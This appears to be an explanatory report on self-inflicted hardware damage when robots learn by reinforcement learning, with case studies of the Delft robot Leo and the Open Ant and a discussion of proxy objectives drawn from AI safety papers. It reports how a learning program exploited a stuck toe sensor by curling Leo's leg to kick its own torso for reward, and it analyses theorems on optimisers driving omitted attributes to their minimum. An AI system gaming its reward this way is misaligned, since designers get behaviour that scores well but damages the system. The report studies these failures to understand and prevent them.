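# Hardware damage and self-harm during reinforcement learning on physical robots

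## How a robot learns by trial and error, and what can break

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Researchers do most of this work in simulators, where a mistake wastes only computing time. On a physical robot, some mistakes break the machine. In *Reinforcement Learning on autonomous humanoid robots*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, Schuitema (2012) called this damage the most important practical difficulty of using the method on robots. The program has to try random actions now and then to improve, and these can damage a robot or wear it down quickly.

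### The learning loop

In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a four-legged robot they built for learning experiments. It weighs 1.2 kg and has a round body 15 cm across, with eight motors, one at each hip and knee. It learns to walk from scratch by trial and error in about an hour.

The program runs the same short cycle over and over. It begins by reading 24 numbers from the sensors: the angle and speed of each of the eight joints, six measurements of how the body is turning and accelerating, and two numbers that give the direction of the goal. It then sends out eight numbers, a target angle for each joint, and the motors drive the legs towards those angles. An overhead camera records how far the robot has moved, and from this the program computes the reward:

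r = (new position − old position) · u

Here u is an arrow of length one pointing in the desired direction, so the reward is only the distance the robot moves that way, and a step backwards scores below zero. A hot motor or a cracked leg does not change the reward unless it slows the robot down, so the robot may learn movements that damage its body.

The learned rule that turns sensor readings into joint commands is the policy. The program does not try to make each single reward as large as possible. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones usually counting less:

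return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps later still counts for about 37% of its full value. A lunge that gains two centimetres but leaves the robot stuck on its back therefore has a poor return, even though its immediate reward is good.

The last part of the cycle is the update. Lupu and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, and the simpler one, SARSA(λ), keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in situation s. In its basic form, after each action it corrects the estimate:

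Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket holds the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, made up of the reward that actually came in plus the estimated value of the next situation and action. The number α sets how far each correction goes. (The λ stands for an addition that also passes part of the correction back to earlier actions.)

The greedy action is the one with the highest estimate. A program that always took it would never test whether another action works better, so it must also explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. Usually it picks an action at random with a small probability ε, typically between 0.01 and 0.20 according to Schuitema. On the Open Ant, ε was 0.255. Each action there was a preset leg movement lasting half a second, so the robot made a random movement about once every two seconds. The second algorithm,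 Soft Actor-Critic, began with about four minutes of purely random commands. The researchers had cut that phase from 5,000 steps to 2,000, partly because random actions could damage the robot.

Early in training, even the greedy actions are erratic. Meijdam (2013), in *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, explains why this happens in one common set-up, where the estimates start out random and too high. The program takes the action with the highest estimate, gets a worse result than estimated, and lowers that estimate, so a different action now ranks highest. This repeats until the estimates are close to their true values. Setting ε to zero would not stop the erratic motion during this phase.

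### Episodes and resets

Many tasks are divided into episodes, which are attempts with a start and an end. For a two-legged walking robot, an episode typically ends with a fall. Before the next one can begin, a person or a machine has to return the robot and its surroundings to a starting position, which is called a reset.

Resetting a simulated robot only requires overwriting some numbers in memory. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained 8,192 simulated copies of a robot dog in parallel, in episodes of 20 seconds. One full round produces about 45 hours of walking experience and ends in 8,192 resets. If a technician needed one minute to pick up and place each robot, those resets would take more than 136 hours. Breaking a simulated robot also requires no repairs, and Schuitema cites the saved maintenance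 time as a reason to simulate first.

In the laboratory, a person lifts the robot, untangles its cables and sets it down again. Lupu and colleagues designed their task to avoid most of this work. When the ant walks out of a circle 30 cm in radius, the arrow u flips to point back through the centre, so the robot is rewarded for turning back and nobody has to carry it. Its power and data cables still occasionally caught on its legs, and the experimenter had to pause the run, free the robot and put it back.

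### The parts of the body

An electric motor spins fast but with little torque, or turning force. A gearbox reduces the speed and increases the torque. In Leo, the Delft walking robot whose gearboxes broke within minutes, each motor turns 193 times for one turn of its joint. The motor, gearbox and control electronics make up an actuator, and each driven joint has one.

Gear teeth cannot fit together perfectly. The gear manufacturers' association AGMA (2024) defines backlash as the clearance between them. Over time, backlash adds to the wear on the gears. In Leo's actuators it was about half a degree. When the motor reverses, it first turns through this gap while the limb stays still. The gap also widens as the gears wear, according to *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026), a paper on how mechanical errors upset robot control. The teeth of worn gears therefore have more room to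 knock against each other.

The structural parts around the actuators include brackets, screws, shells and leg segments, which are 3D-printed on the Open Ant. Sensors measure joint angles, body rotation and, on some robots, contact between foot and floor. They also break, and a failed sensor gives the learning program false readings.

### How each kind of damage happens

Gear teeth take their hardest knocks when torque changes sign. As long as the motor pushes one way, the teeth press together on one side. When the command flips, the driving tooth lets go of its neighbour, crosses the gap with almost nothing to hold it back, picks up speed and strikes the tooth on the far side. This is backlash re-engagement. For a limb that is heavy compared with the effective inertia of the motor, Meijdam derived the peak torque in the gears, ignoring friction:

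T_peak = T + √(T² + 2Tθk)

T is the motor's torque at the joint, θ the size of the gap and k the stiffness of the connection between motor and limb. With no gap, the peak would be 2T because the motor applies its torque suddenly. With the values from Meijdam's test rig (a full torque of 3.2 newton metres, a gap of 0.01 radians and a stiffness of 264 newton metres per radian), the formula gives about 8.4 newton metres, roughly 2.6 times what the motor delivers. The peak is somewhat lower with a lighter limb.

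One knock does no visible harm. The damage comes from repetition, through fatigue: a tooth that survives one load easily will crack after enough loads of the same size. Meijdam took the last gear in the actuator to be a common aluminium alloy, and the fatigue curve for that alloy is steep. Doubling the stress cuts the number of knocks a tooth can take by a factor of about fourteen. To predict a failure, one adds up the share of the gear's life that each knock consumes:

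J = Σ 1/(45Nᵢ)

Nᵢ is the number of knocks of that strength that a tooth would withstand, and 45 is the number of teeth, assuming they share the load equally. The gear should fail when J reaches 1. Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017) later used the same sum in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*. The sum shows why random commands are so hard on gears. A random command can switch a motor from full forward to full reverse in a single step, which makes reversals both more frequent and more forceful, and their force adds far more to the damage than their number.

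Falls do a different kind of harm, and Koryakovskiy and colleagues count them separately. The robot speeds up as it falls and stops almost instantly when it hits the floor. The shock passes through whichever part lands first into the joints and electronics. Schuitema estimates that the impact of a fall grows faster than the cube of a robot's height, so a robot twice as tall hits the floor more than eight times as hard. Each footstep is a smaller impact of the same kind, and sends a jolt up the leg into the gears. Learning can't eliminate these impacts, because walking requires the feet to hit the ground.

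Lupu and colleagues report that such loads damaged the Open Ant during its development. A hip cover fractured, leg housings cracked under accumulated stress, and one leg broke during an experiment. That leg was missing a screw, which may have put the load in the wrong place. The team repaired it within ten minutes and carried on.

A motor can overheat without any impact. The current that produces torque also heats the motor's windings, at a rate equal to the current squared times the resistance. Torque is roughly proportional to current, so doubling the torque produces about four times the heat. A motor can overheat even when the joint is still, because holding a bent knee under load also takes torque. When Lupu and colleagues weighed down a cheaper version of their robot so that its joints could not move, a knee motor reached its 72 °C limit and shut off after about 30 minutes. The motor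 was too weak for the job. They calculated that the knee needs about 0.54 newton metres in ordinary walking, but the motor's nominal torque is 0.28 newton metres.

Motors also heat up slowly. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) studied the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. An extra 10 watts of heating warms a motor by half a degree in 20 seconds, but by about 20 degrees if it continues long enough. With 5 kg on its back, a robot running a policy trained without regard to motor temperature walked for 19 minutes before it shut down. The shutdown protects the motor, but a legged robot may well fall if its knee loses power mid-stride.

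A robot can also hit itself. If its permitted joint angles include positions in which two limbs would occupy the same space, the robot will eventually try one while exploring. The parts collide, and the motors may keep pushing against the obstruction and heat up. The Open Ant's designers prevented this by choosing leg geometry and joint limits that keep its parts from colliding under any command. This is harder to do for robots with longer limbs or several fingers on one hand.

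Finally, surfaces that rub wear away. The Open Ant gradually wore holes in its feet, so the team fitted them with rubbery plastic socks. Its feet also ground fine dust out of the wooden floor, and the dust changed the grip while the robot was still learning. Fingertips that grip and turn objects thousands of times wear down in the same way.

### What "self-harm" means here, and when it happens

"Self-harm" in this report means damage that a robot's own learned or exploratory actions cause to its body. The term implies neither intent nor feeling. It excludes damage from outside, such as when somebody overloaded one of the Open Ant's leg shells by hand and broke it. The leg with the missing screw is a mixed case, because the robot's movement put the load on a part that faulty assembly had weakened. Mixed cases are common enough that the cause of a breakage is often a matter of judgement.

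Meijdam distinguishes three sources of stress during training. The task itself loads some parts. The program has to reach harmful states, such as a fall, before it can learn to avoid them. It also produces fast random motions at the start, and Meijdam thought only these might be removed without hurting the learning. Leo's gears failed sooner in that first phase than later, when the program was refining a gait it already had.

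After deployment, a policy that has stopped learning usually stops exploring too. Any harm then comes from the learned behaviour itself and builds up with hours of use. The overheated Go2 is one example. Another is Qian and colleagues' Unitree A1, which stopped after about 7 minutes with 3 kg on its back because its front-left knee motor had become too hot. Both robots ran policies trained in simulation, so random exploration on the hardware cannot explain either shutdown. If a robot keeps learning in service, exploration and the wear it causes continue for as long as the robot works. Lupu and colleagues built the Open Ant to study this setting.

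## Why a reward that leaves out the body can lead to damage

The Open Ant's reward has no term for the condition of the robot's body. AI safety researchers argue that when an objective leaves out a quantity that trades off against it, optimisation pushes that quantity to a bad value. The argument holds under its assumptions, but a learning robot meets only some of them.

### The omitted-variable argument

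*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path, and going around it would take longer, so the robot will probably knock it over. The paper argues that an objective covering only one part of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest, so an agent pursuing it may cause great disruption for a tiny gain. Better learning does not fix this, because the harmful behaviour earns the most reward.

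The reasoning about the vase also applies to the robot's own body. Meijdam explains that in reinforcement learning, everything outside the learning program counts as its environment, and that includes a gear tooth as much as the vase. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to do more harm than good on average, because the current state of the world reflects what people want. A new gearbox is an extreme case, since wear can only make it worse.

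*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes this concern as a theorem. In its model, the state of the world, s, is a list of attributes, which for a robot could include its speed and the condition of its gears. The designer's utility U rises with every attribute, but so does the function C in the resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0, so the attributes can't all rise at once. The robot receives a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and it keeps improving it for as long as it can.

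If this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose the gears, which the proxy leaves out, were still in better than their worst possible condition. The robot could then let their condition decline slightly, which would loosen the constraint and allow more speed. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

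The paper's example is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes, utility is their sum, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy covers only two attributes and none can fall below zero, maximizing the proxy raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

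Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum is not always a mistake. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it "may not even be suboptimal", and wearing out gears may be the right choice if they are cheap and quick to replace. A second theorem gives conditions under which the result must be bad. The first is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. For any given level of utility, there is a minimum low enough to guarantee that complete optimisation ends at or below that level.

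This model only loosely fits a robot in training. Speed and gear life trade off only once the robot walks well. While it is still learning, its stumbling is both slow and rough on the gears, so early progress may improve both. Training on hardware also usually stops long before optimisation is complete. A broken gear can be fixed with a spare part and some repair time, so the theorem's conclusion of unlimited losses does not follow. The theorem also covers only damage that increases the reward, so it does not apply to a random command that slams a motor into reverse, which wears the gear without gaining any distance.

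The paper offers two repairs. The first is to forbid any change in the missing attributes, but no walking robot could comply, because every step wears its gears. Amodei and colleagues suggest a limited budget of impact, which would suit gears better. The second repair is to let the designer revise the objective at regular intervals, so that it always covers whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions, and if it never destroys anything without a gain in the proxy. A gear that fails in minutes makes the first condition hard to meet, and random exploration violates the second. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works on limiting optimisation power. For a robot, that could mean ending the training once the gait is good enough.

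### Two gaits and one gear

In an invented example, a robot can walk in two ways. Gait A covers 12 metres a minute, and a gear lasts 480 minutes. Gait B covers 15 metres a minute but hits the floor harder, and a gear lasts 12 minutes. A program rewarded only for distance picks B. In eight hours, B covers 7,200 metres and wears out 40 gears, while A covers 5,760 metres and wears out one.

Now subtract a penalty of c metres for every worn-out gear. The net reward per minute becomes:

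A: 12 − c/480

B: 15 − c/12

The two are equal when 3 = c(1/12 − 1/480), so gait A scores higher once c exceeds about 37 metres. The penalty can also be too large. When c exceeds 5,760 metres, gait A scores below zero, and standing still scores higher than either gait. Schuitema saw a milder version of this problem in simulation, where high penalties for time and energy sometimes made learning to walk take at least five times as long because they interfered with the first steps.

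The example also leaves out repair time, as happens in training if the clock stops while somebody changes the gear. If the clock kept running and each change took more than about 3.1 minutes, A would cover more ground than B in the long run, even without a penalty.

### Why adding a penalty may not be enough

The calculation assumes that someone can count worn-out gears. A motor may have sensors for position, temperature and load, but it has none for cracks in the gear teeth. In Meijdam's gearbox tests, failure was so hard to detect automatically that someone had to stop the motor regularly and inspect the gears by hand.

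An alternative is to calculate the wear. *Prolonging Tool Life* (2025) draws on Miner's rule to bring the lifespan of a robot's tools into reinforcement learning. Miner's rule is the same kind of sum as J, the fatigue sum for Leo's gears. Such calculations can be very inaccurate, and Meijdam's better prediction of gear life was off by a factor of about 40.

The learning program may have no information about wear, even when an engineer does. Schuitema's walking program for the robot Leo used ten numbers as input: the angle and speed of the torso and of each hip and knee. These numbers can be the same whether a gear is new or nearly broken. When a gear tooth snaps, a penalty for the break mostly lowers the estimated value of actions from the last fraction of a second, although the damage built up over thousands of earlier knocks.

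Some recent work does represent the condition of the joints. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) gives each joint a health value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the command by it, so a joint at 0.6 delivers 60% of the commanded torque. This helps a robot cope with a weak joint but does not by itself teach it to protect a healthy one, because the weakness is either fixed for the whole episode or introduced partway through, not caused by the robot's own movements.

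Then there is the discount. Schuitema sets it from the time scale of the task:

γ = e^(−h/τ)

Here h is the time between decisions and τ is the time constant of the task. For walking, τ was 8.7 seconds, enough for several footsteps, and h was 1/30 of a second, which gives a γ of about 0.996. A penalty after t seconds has a weight of e^(−t/τ). If a gear breaks after 12 minutes, the exponent is −720/8.7, or about −83, so the weight is roughly 10⁻³⁶. Gait B's lead over gait A, discounted in the same way, is about 0.44 metres. A program that starts with a new gear and can track the gear's age would therefore choose A only if the penalty were at least around 4 × 10³⁵ metres.

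A longer horizon is the obvious answer, but it is less clear whether this works in practice. γ would have to be about 0.99995 to give a break 12 minutes away a weight of 37%. *Planning or Learning* (2026), a study of maintenance scheduling, found that one learning algorithm had higher failure rates than another, and suggested that bearing failures lay too far in the future to affect the first algorithm's choices. But raising γ to 0.999 changed its behaviour little. The paper names other possible causes, including the scale of the rewards and the exploration schedule.

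If the program cannot sense wear, however, breaks look like accidents that happen to gait B once in every 21,600 decisions, and some happen soon enough to affect the program's estimates. Averaged over many breaks, those estimates would put the threshold back at about 37 metres, but the program would have to break a great many gears to learn that average.

It is better to penalize wear as it happens, with a small deduction for each knock. The penalty then comes at the same step as the reward, so discounting shrinks both by the same factor. This requires a usable estimate of wear at every step, so the measurement problem remains.

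### Three rival explanations

If a gear breaks an hour into training, the cause could be the missing penalty, the random commands, or the gear itself.

A reward that leaves out the body can lead a robot to damage itself by succeeding at its task. As the program gets better at covering ground, it runs the machine closer to its limits, and it keeps doing so after training ends. The objective can also change how roughly a robot explores. In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a robot hand explored without any task, earning reward for outcomes that its own model had failed to predict. The peak impact in each attempt was between 5 and 15 newtons. With an added penalty for impacts, it fell to between 0 and 5 newtons, partly because the hand touched objects less under one version of the curiosity reward. Leo is harder to explain this way.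 Its gears broke even though its reward penalised falls and energy use, so the cause would have to be the lack of a term for gear wear in particular.

Exploration can itself cause damage, because a robot cannot learn from a penalty until it has done something harmful. Amodei and colleagues therefore treat safe exploration as a separate problem from wrong objectives, because a designer may write the right reward and still see harm while the program is learning. They warn that "badly chosen actions may destroy the agent", and choosing actions at random does nothing to avoid the dangerous ones. Koryakovskiy and colleagues likewise call exploration "intrinsically risky". Leo seems to support this, since an early version walked for eight hours under a pre-programmed controller but lasted only five minutes when it was learning.

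Meijdam's measurements complicate that explanation. When a motor of the same type swung a pendulum with purely random commands, its gears lasted more than three hours on average. Meijdam concluded that random motions contribute only slightly to Leo's short life, although the thesis's final chapter says simply that they contribute. Because the pendulum never hit the floor, the test leaves out damage from the falls and stumbles that random commands also cause on a walking robot. It is good evidence that random reversals alone did not break Leo's gears in five minutes, but weaker evidence that exploration as a whole was harmless.

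One explanation is that the hardware is too fragile. Schuitema writes that "robotic hardware is often simply not suitable for RL". On this view, any learner makes mistakes, so the robot has to be able to survive them. In Leo's first tests, the aluminium brackets sold with the motors broke several times, and the remedy for the hips was thicker brackets of better aluminium, with no change to the learning program. Leo could last much longer under gentler control, and walked for eight hours with a pre-programmed controller, but even that fell short of the design goal of days of operation.

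### How to tell them apart

The most useful test is to run a trained policy on the robot with new gears and exploration switched off. If the gears still break quickly, exploration during that run cannot be the cause. The test also needs a run with a gentle hand-written controller on the same robot, because gears that break under both controllers suggest a hardware problem. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation is the main cause.

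| Test | Reward is the main cause | Exploration is the main cause | Hardware is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the finished policy without exploration | Gears break quickly, but last under a gentle controller | Gears last about as long as under a gentle controller | Gears break quickly under both |
| Add a good wear penalty and retrain | The finished policy is much gentler | Many gears still break early in training | Gears still break often |
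| Smooth the random commands and retrain | The finished policy is as rough as before | Far fewer gears break early in training | Gears still break often |
| Fit stronger gears and retrain | Gears last longer at first, but the program may learn a rougher gait | Gears last longer, with most breaks still early in training | Few gears break at any stage |

The first test requires both setting ε to zero and stopping learning, because the erratic corrections of early training would continue if the policy kept learning. It also requires new gears, since fatigue from training could cause old ones to break hours later. The policy should rarely fall before the test begins, because one that still falls often has not finished training. Meijdam compared fall rates with and without exploration in simulation and saw signs that exploration added falls, but the differences between the algorithms were too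 small to be significant.

The overheated Go2 and A1 robot dogs come close to the first test, since neither was exploring on the hardware. But their shutdowns do not show whether the reward or the motors were at fault, and overheating may behave quite differently from gear fatigue.

The shares of blame also don't have to add up to 100%. For example, a robot might break 12 gears in a day of training. Without random commands it would break 2, and with stronger gears but the same commands it would break 1. Exploration then accounts for 10 breaks and weak hardware for 11. These add up to more than 12 because most of the breaks required both.

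## The walking robot Leo, whose gearboxes broke within minutes

The Delft team built Leo, a two-legged walking robot, for reinforcement learning. Leo's hip gearboxes broke so often that they limited which experiments the team could run. Schuitema's thesis records the breakages and the exact rewards Leo was learning from, so readers can check the rival explanations against a real case.

### The robot and its eight-hour test

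Leo is about 50 cm tall and weighs about 1.7 kg. A 1.72-metre boom connects its hips to a pivot in the middle of the floor. The boom supplies power, keeps the robot from falling sideways and makes it walk in circles. Leo uses its one arm to stand up after a fall. Seven Dynamixel RX-28 motors, each sold with its gearbox and electronics in one casing, drive the hips, knees, ankles and shoulder. Each motor delivers at most about 3 newton metres of torque.

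The team designed Leo to walk for days and survive falls and collisions with itself. In earlier simulations, a similar robot had needed at least 20 hours and hundreds of falls to learn to walk. The team therefore kept Leo small, put foam on both sides of the upper torso and protected the hip motors with a leaf spring and more foam. Early tests still exposed weak points. The heavy cooler on the processor bent the circuit board every time Leo hit the floor, until contacts came loose.

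After fixing these faults, the team ran Leo under a pre-programmed controller for about eight hours, including 2.3 hours of resting on the floor to cool its motors. It took more than 43,000 steps, covered over six kilometres and fell 30 times, mostly on purpose for these rests. A software bug ended the test. The team then found a failed angle sensor in one ankle, a failed foot sensor and severe damage to the hip gearboxes, so eight hours was probably close to the limit for the hips even without any learning.

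The test also showed that wear changes the robot a program is learning to control. Every 20 minutes, Schuitema recorded two minutes of movement and tested how well each recording predicted the others. The prediction errors were about three times as large between recordings made far apart in time, most likely because the ankle sensor was failing. The team replaced the sensors in the motors with magnetic ones that have no rubbing contacts.

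Heat had a similar effect. In early trials, Leo could take 50 or more steps without falling, but after half an hour its motors reached about 75 °C and it typically fell after five steps. Hot copper has a higher resistance, so the same voltage produces less torque. The team made the software raise the voltage as the motors warmed up, which kept the gait roughly the same up to about 70 °C.

### One leg and a stair step

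The first learning task on the real robot was much simpler than walking. The team fixed Leo's torso to a stand with the robot's feet off the floor, and the program had to place the left foot on a step. The edge of the step stuck out, so the leg had to swing backwards before it could go up. Twenty times a second, the program chose one of five voltages for the hip and one of five for the knee. It picked at random 5% of the time, or about once a second.

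The program received 100 points when both heel and toe touched the step, and lost 3.75 points at every decision, or 75 per second, so it had to finish in less than about 1.3 seconds to earn a positive total. The reward did not penalise movements that could damage the robot, such as hitting the step hard, reversing a motor at full voltage or striking another part of its body.

Leo learned the task in about 15 minutes. The hip gearbox was damaged "a few times", in Schuitema's words, and the team left those runs out of the results. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing the robot with a simulation in which nothing breaks, but it means the published learning curve includes only runs without that damage.

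In one of the discarded failures, a broken contact sensor in the toe always reported contact, so the program needed only the heel signal to collect its 100 points. The leg could produce that signal by curling backwards until the heel hit the lower torso. In a footnote, Schuitema recalls coming back from a coffee break to find that the robot had learned to kick itself this way.

Van Vliet, the student who ran these experiments, gives the same account, except for how often the toe sensor stuck. The preface to van Vliet (2010), *Accelerating flat reinforcement learning on a robot by using subgoals*, says of robots, "Seeing it learn something it is not supposed to is fun." Schuitema writes that the sensor stuck once, while van Vliet and a later paper, *Accelerating reinforcement learning on a robot by using subgoals* by van Vliet, Caarls and colleagues, report that it stuck several times. None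 of the three sources attributes a breakage to the kicks.

The kicking depended on both a false sensor reading and a reward that did not account for harm to the robot's body. If the toe sensor had worked, the robot would have earned nothing for putting its heel against its torso. A penalty for self-collision might have outweighed the reward for kicking, but the robot would have needed some way to tell its torso from the step, because the heel sensor registered both as the same contact.

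The hip gears broke even though the robot hung from a stand, where it could not fall and its legs carried no weight. Van Vliet kept 25 runs of about 13 minutes each, roughly five and a half hours of learning in total. If "a few" breakages means three or four, a hip gearbox lasted very roughly an hour or two, compared with minutes when Leo tried to learn to walk.

### What the walking reward priced

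For walking, the program controlled three motors, at both hips and the knee of the swinging leg. It chose among seven voltages for each motor 30 times a second, and again picked at random 5% of the time, or about three times every two seconds. The reward had four parts. Each foot moves forward a metre for every metre walked, so Leo earned about 600 points per metre. The last column of the table converts the penalties into metres at that rate.

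| What the reward counted | Points | Equivalent distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the swinging foot | +300 per metre forwards, −300 per metre backwards | – |
| Time | −1 per decision, or −30 per second | 5 cm per second |
| Electrical energy used by the hips and knees | −3 per joule | 5 mm per joule |
| A fall | −125 | 21 cm |

A fall lost Leo somewhat more reward than it could earn by walking 21 cm, because besides incurring a penalty, the fall ended the attempt and the chance to earn more. Schuitema based the size of the penalty on a trick seen in simulation, not on the damage a fall does. The program could earn a quick reward by throwing one leg far forward and then falling over. The penalty had to exceed that reward, or the robot would spend long periods practising the trick instead of walking.

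In *Robot Leo's first steps*, an article in the Delft university publication Delta, Schuitema also warned against setting the fall penalty too high, because the robot would then prefer to stand still. The penalty had to be neither too low nor too high for the robot to learn, and it was not based on the cost of a new gearbox.

The reward included no penalty for gear wear. The energy penalty came closest, because a motor driven against its own movement draws extra current. With the motor constants in the thesis, the penalty for one decision at full voltage is about 0.6 points if the joint is already turning at 3 radians per second in the direction the motor is pushing, and about 2 points if it is turning the other way. The difference equals the reward for walking about 2.4 millimetres. When a joint is barely moving, the penalty for full voltage is the same in either direction, so constant reversal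 is penalized no more than steady pushing, although only the reversals make the gear teeth knock.

### Broken teeth and softer couplings

During the stair-step runs and the first attempts at walking, the team regularly found broken teeth on the all-metal gears. Schuitema suspected that the joints were accelerating too suddenly, both when the foot hit the floor and when the voltage changed randomly. The team fitted an elastic coupling between each hip and knee motor and the bracket it moved, so the joint could give a little under a sharp load.

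The knees then lasted for hours. The hip gearboxes still typically broke after 5 to 10 minutes of learning to walk, so the team gave the hips couplings about a third as stiff, and the mean time between failures rose to about 30 minutes. We can't tell from this which loads had been breaking the teeth, because a soft coupling cushions the gears both when the motor reverses and when a foot lands.

The couplings also made learning harder in principle, because the robot could no longer measure the leg's position exactly. The angle sensor sits on the motor's side of the coupling, and nothing measures the limb on the other side. At a torque of 2.5 newton metres, the knee coupling twists by about one degree and the softer hip coupling by about 2.7 degrees.

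The learning method assumes that the current readings contain everything needed to predict what an action will do (the Markov property). A spring in the joint can violate this assumption, because the same readings can be followed by different movements, depending on how far the spring is twisted and whether it is winding or unwinding.

Meijdam compared the natural vibration of Leo's joints with the rate at which its program made decisions. As a rule of thumb, a program can treat a joint as rigid if the joint naturally vibrates at least five times faster than the program makes decisions. Leo's program made 30 decisions a second, so its joints would have to vibrate at least 150 times a second. The knee vibrates only about 70 times a second, and the hip vibrates at nearly the same rate as the decisions.

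Extra sensors on the limbs could restore the missing information, but they would add an angle and a speed for each of the four joints. That would raise the program's input from 10 numbers to 18, and learning slows steeply as the input grows. Schuitema accepted the softer hips without knowing how much they harmed the learning, because the alternative was to redesign the robot. The simulations did not include the couplings, so they could not show the size of this effect.

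### Starting from a hand-written controller

In simulation, Leo learned to walk from scratch in about three hours on a flat floor. Adding the real robot's 10-millisecond delay between sensing and acting raised this to about five hours, and adding the bumps of the laboratory floor raised it to about six. The bumps also roughly doubled the number of falls. A few millimetres of unevenness is an obstacle for legs as short as Leo's, so the researchers levelled the floor with foam and laminate until its height varied by only about 3 mm.

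The number of falls was still the main obstacle. Schuitema estimated that the simulated robot fell at least 5,000 times before it could walk, and judged that the real one would not survive that. To skip the worst part of the learning, the team used a hand-written controller to make the robot walk for the first few minutes, with some random actions mixed in. The learning program used the data from this period to estimate the value of each action, then took over control and continued learning as before.

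In simulation, performance dipped after the handover. After about an hour it was significantly better than the hand-written controller's, but after about five hours the advantage was no longer significant. The team ran the method on the real robot only once, for 4.5 hours, because parts and repairs were too expensive to allow a second run. Performance dipped again, then recovered to about the level of the hand-written controller and was occasionally better.

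Leo broke down about every 30 minutes during this run, usually because a hip gearbox failed. The team repaired it about nine times, and vertical lines on the learning curve in the thesis mark the repairs. After each repair, the program resumed with what it had already learned.

Later summaries describe the experiment more favorably. In the thesis abstract, Schuitema writes that Leo was able to mimic the controller "and even improve" on it within hours, but in the results chapter he declines to draw conclusions about performance from a single run and calls it a proof of concept. Delta reported that Leo took about five hours to teach itself to walk, not counting the time it needed to get up. That figure matches the simulation, but the physical robot never finished learning to walk from scratch because its gears broke first.

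### How far one robot's record goes

Ordinary footsteps cannot have broken Leo's hips in the five minutes it lasted when learning from scratch. The hips had survived 43,000 steps in the long test. Leo took about two steps a second in that test, and at that rate it could have taken only about 600 in five minutes.

The pre-programmed controller also gave sudden full-voltage commands, but these did not destroy the gears within minutes. The version printed in the thesis applied full voltage to the swinging knee at the start of every step, and its formula implies the same for the swinging hip.

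Falls are a more plausible cause. The simulated robot fell 5,000 times in six hours of practice, or about 14 times a minute even if the falls were spread evenly. At that rate, Leo would have fallen about 70 times in five minutes, more than twice as many times as in the entire eight-hour test. The hip gears also lasted longer on the stand, where falling was impossible. But learning to walk involved stumbles and more frequent random commands as well as falls, and no experiment on the real robot varied these three factors one at a time.

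The rise from 5 minutes to 30 is also hard to interpret. Schuitema credits the softer couplings, while Meijdam attributes the difference to whether the robot was learning from scratch or refining a gait. The 4.5-hour run differed from the early attempts in both ways, so we cannot tell from the thesis data how much each change contributed.

The 30-minute figure is rough. If breakages come at random at a steady rate, nine of them in 4.5 hours are compatible with a true average between about 16 and 66 minutes. Also, 5% of Leo's actions were random until the end of the run, so the run cannot show how long the gears would have lasted under the learned gait alone.

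In the thesis, Schuitema puts much of the blame on the hardware. The motors typically reached their maximum temperature within 30 minutes and the gearboxes broke frequently, so one could conclude that the combination of motors and gearboxes was "simply undersized". But larger motors would make the robot heavier, and a heavier robot hits the floor harder. Schuitema instead suggests other types of drive, including motors that turn the joint directly without a gearbox.

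Koryakovskiy was still using Leo six years later for the experiments in *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics* (2018). Leo's failure times are a poor guide to how long robots with other motors would last, since a different gearbox might last a hundred times longer under the same commands. But its failures show that penalizing falls and energy use does not always protect a learning robot's gears.

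## Case reports from later legged robots

The Open Ant's reward had none of the penalties in Leo's, yet its builders report no broken metal gears. The robot's motors, low body and software limits on each joint probably explain this.

### Twenty hours on a reward for progress alone

The Open Ant is modelled on a simulated robot from Gymnasium, a widely used collection of reinforcement learning tasks. The simulated ant's reward has a bonus for staying upright, a penalty for large commands and an optional penalty for strong forces on the body. Lupu and colleagues left out all three and rewarded only progress back and forth across the circle.

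The team ran five trials with SARSA(λ), five with Soft Actor-Critic, and apparently another five with Soft Actor-Critic on a cheaper version of the robot with plastic gears. Each trial lasted 80 minutes, for a total of about 20 hours of learning. With SARSA(λ), the robot learned to walk slowly but competently, at 2 to 4 centimetres a second, within about an hour in every trial. All the Soft Actor-Critic trials also ended in stable walking.

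The paper reports one breakage in those trials, the leg with the missing screw. If breakages occur randomly at a constant rate, one in 20 hours is compatible with a true average time between breakages of anywhere from about four hours to several hundred. Even four hours is far longer than the 30 minutes Leo lasted with its softer couplings.

The paper is inconsistent about which algorithm was running when the leg broke. The caption under the SARSA(λ) learning curves describes the break as the only interruption in those five trials and cites a photograph of the broken leg, but the photograph's own caption places the break in a Soft Actor-Critic experiment. The main text does not resolve the conflict. SARSA(λ) seems slightly more likely, because the caption under the Soft Actor-Critic curves attributes all the marked stops to tangled cables. Either way, a single break with a screw missing is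 not enough evidence that one algorithm damages the robot more than the other.

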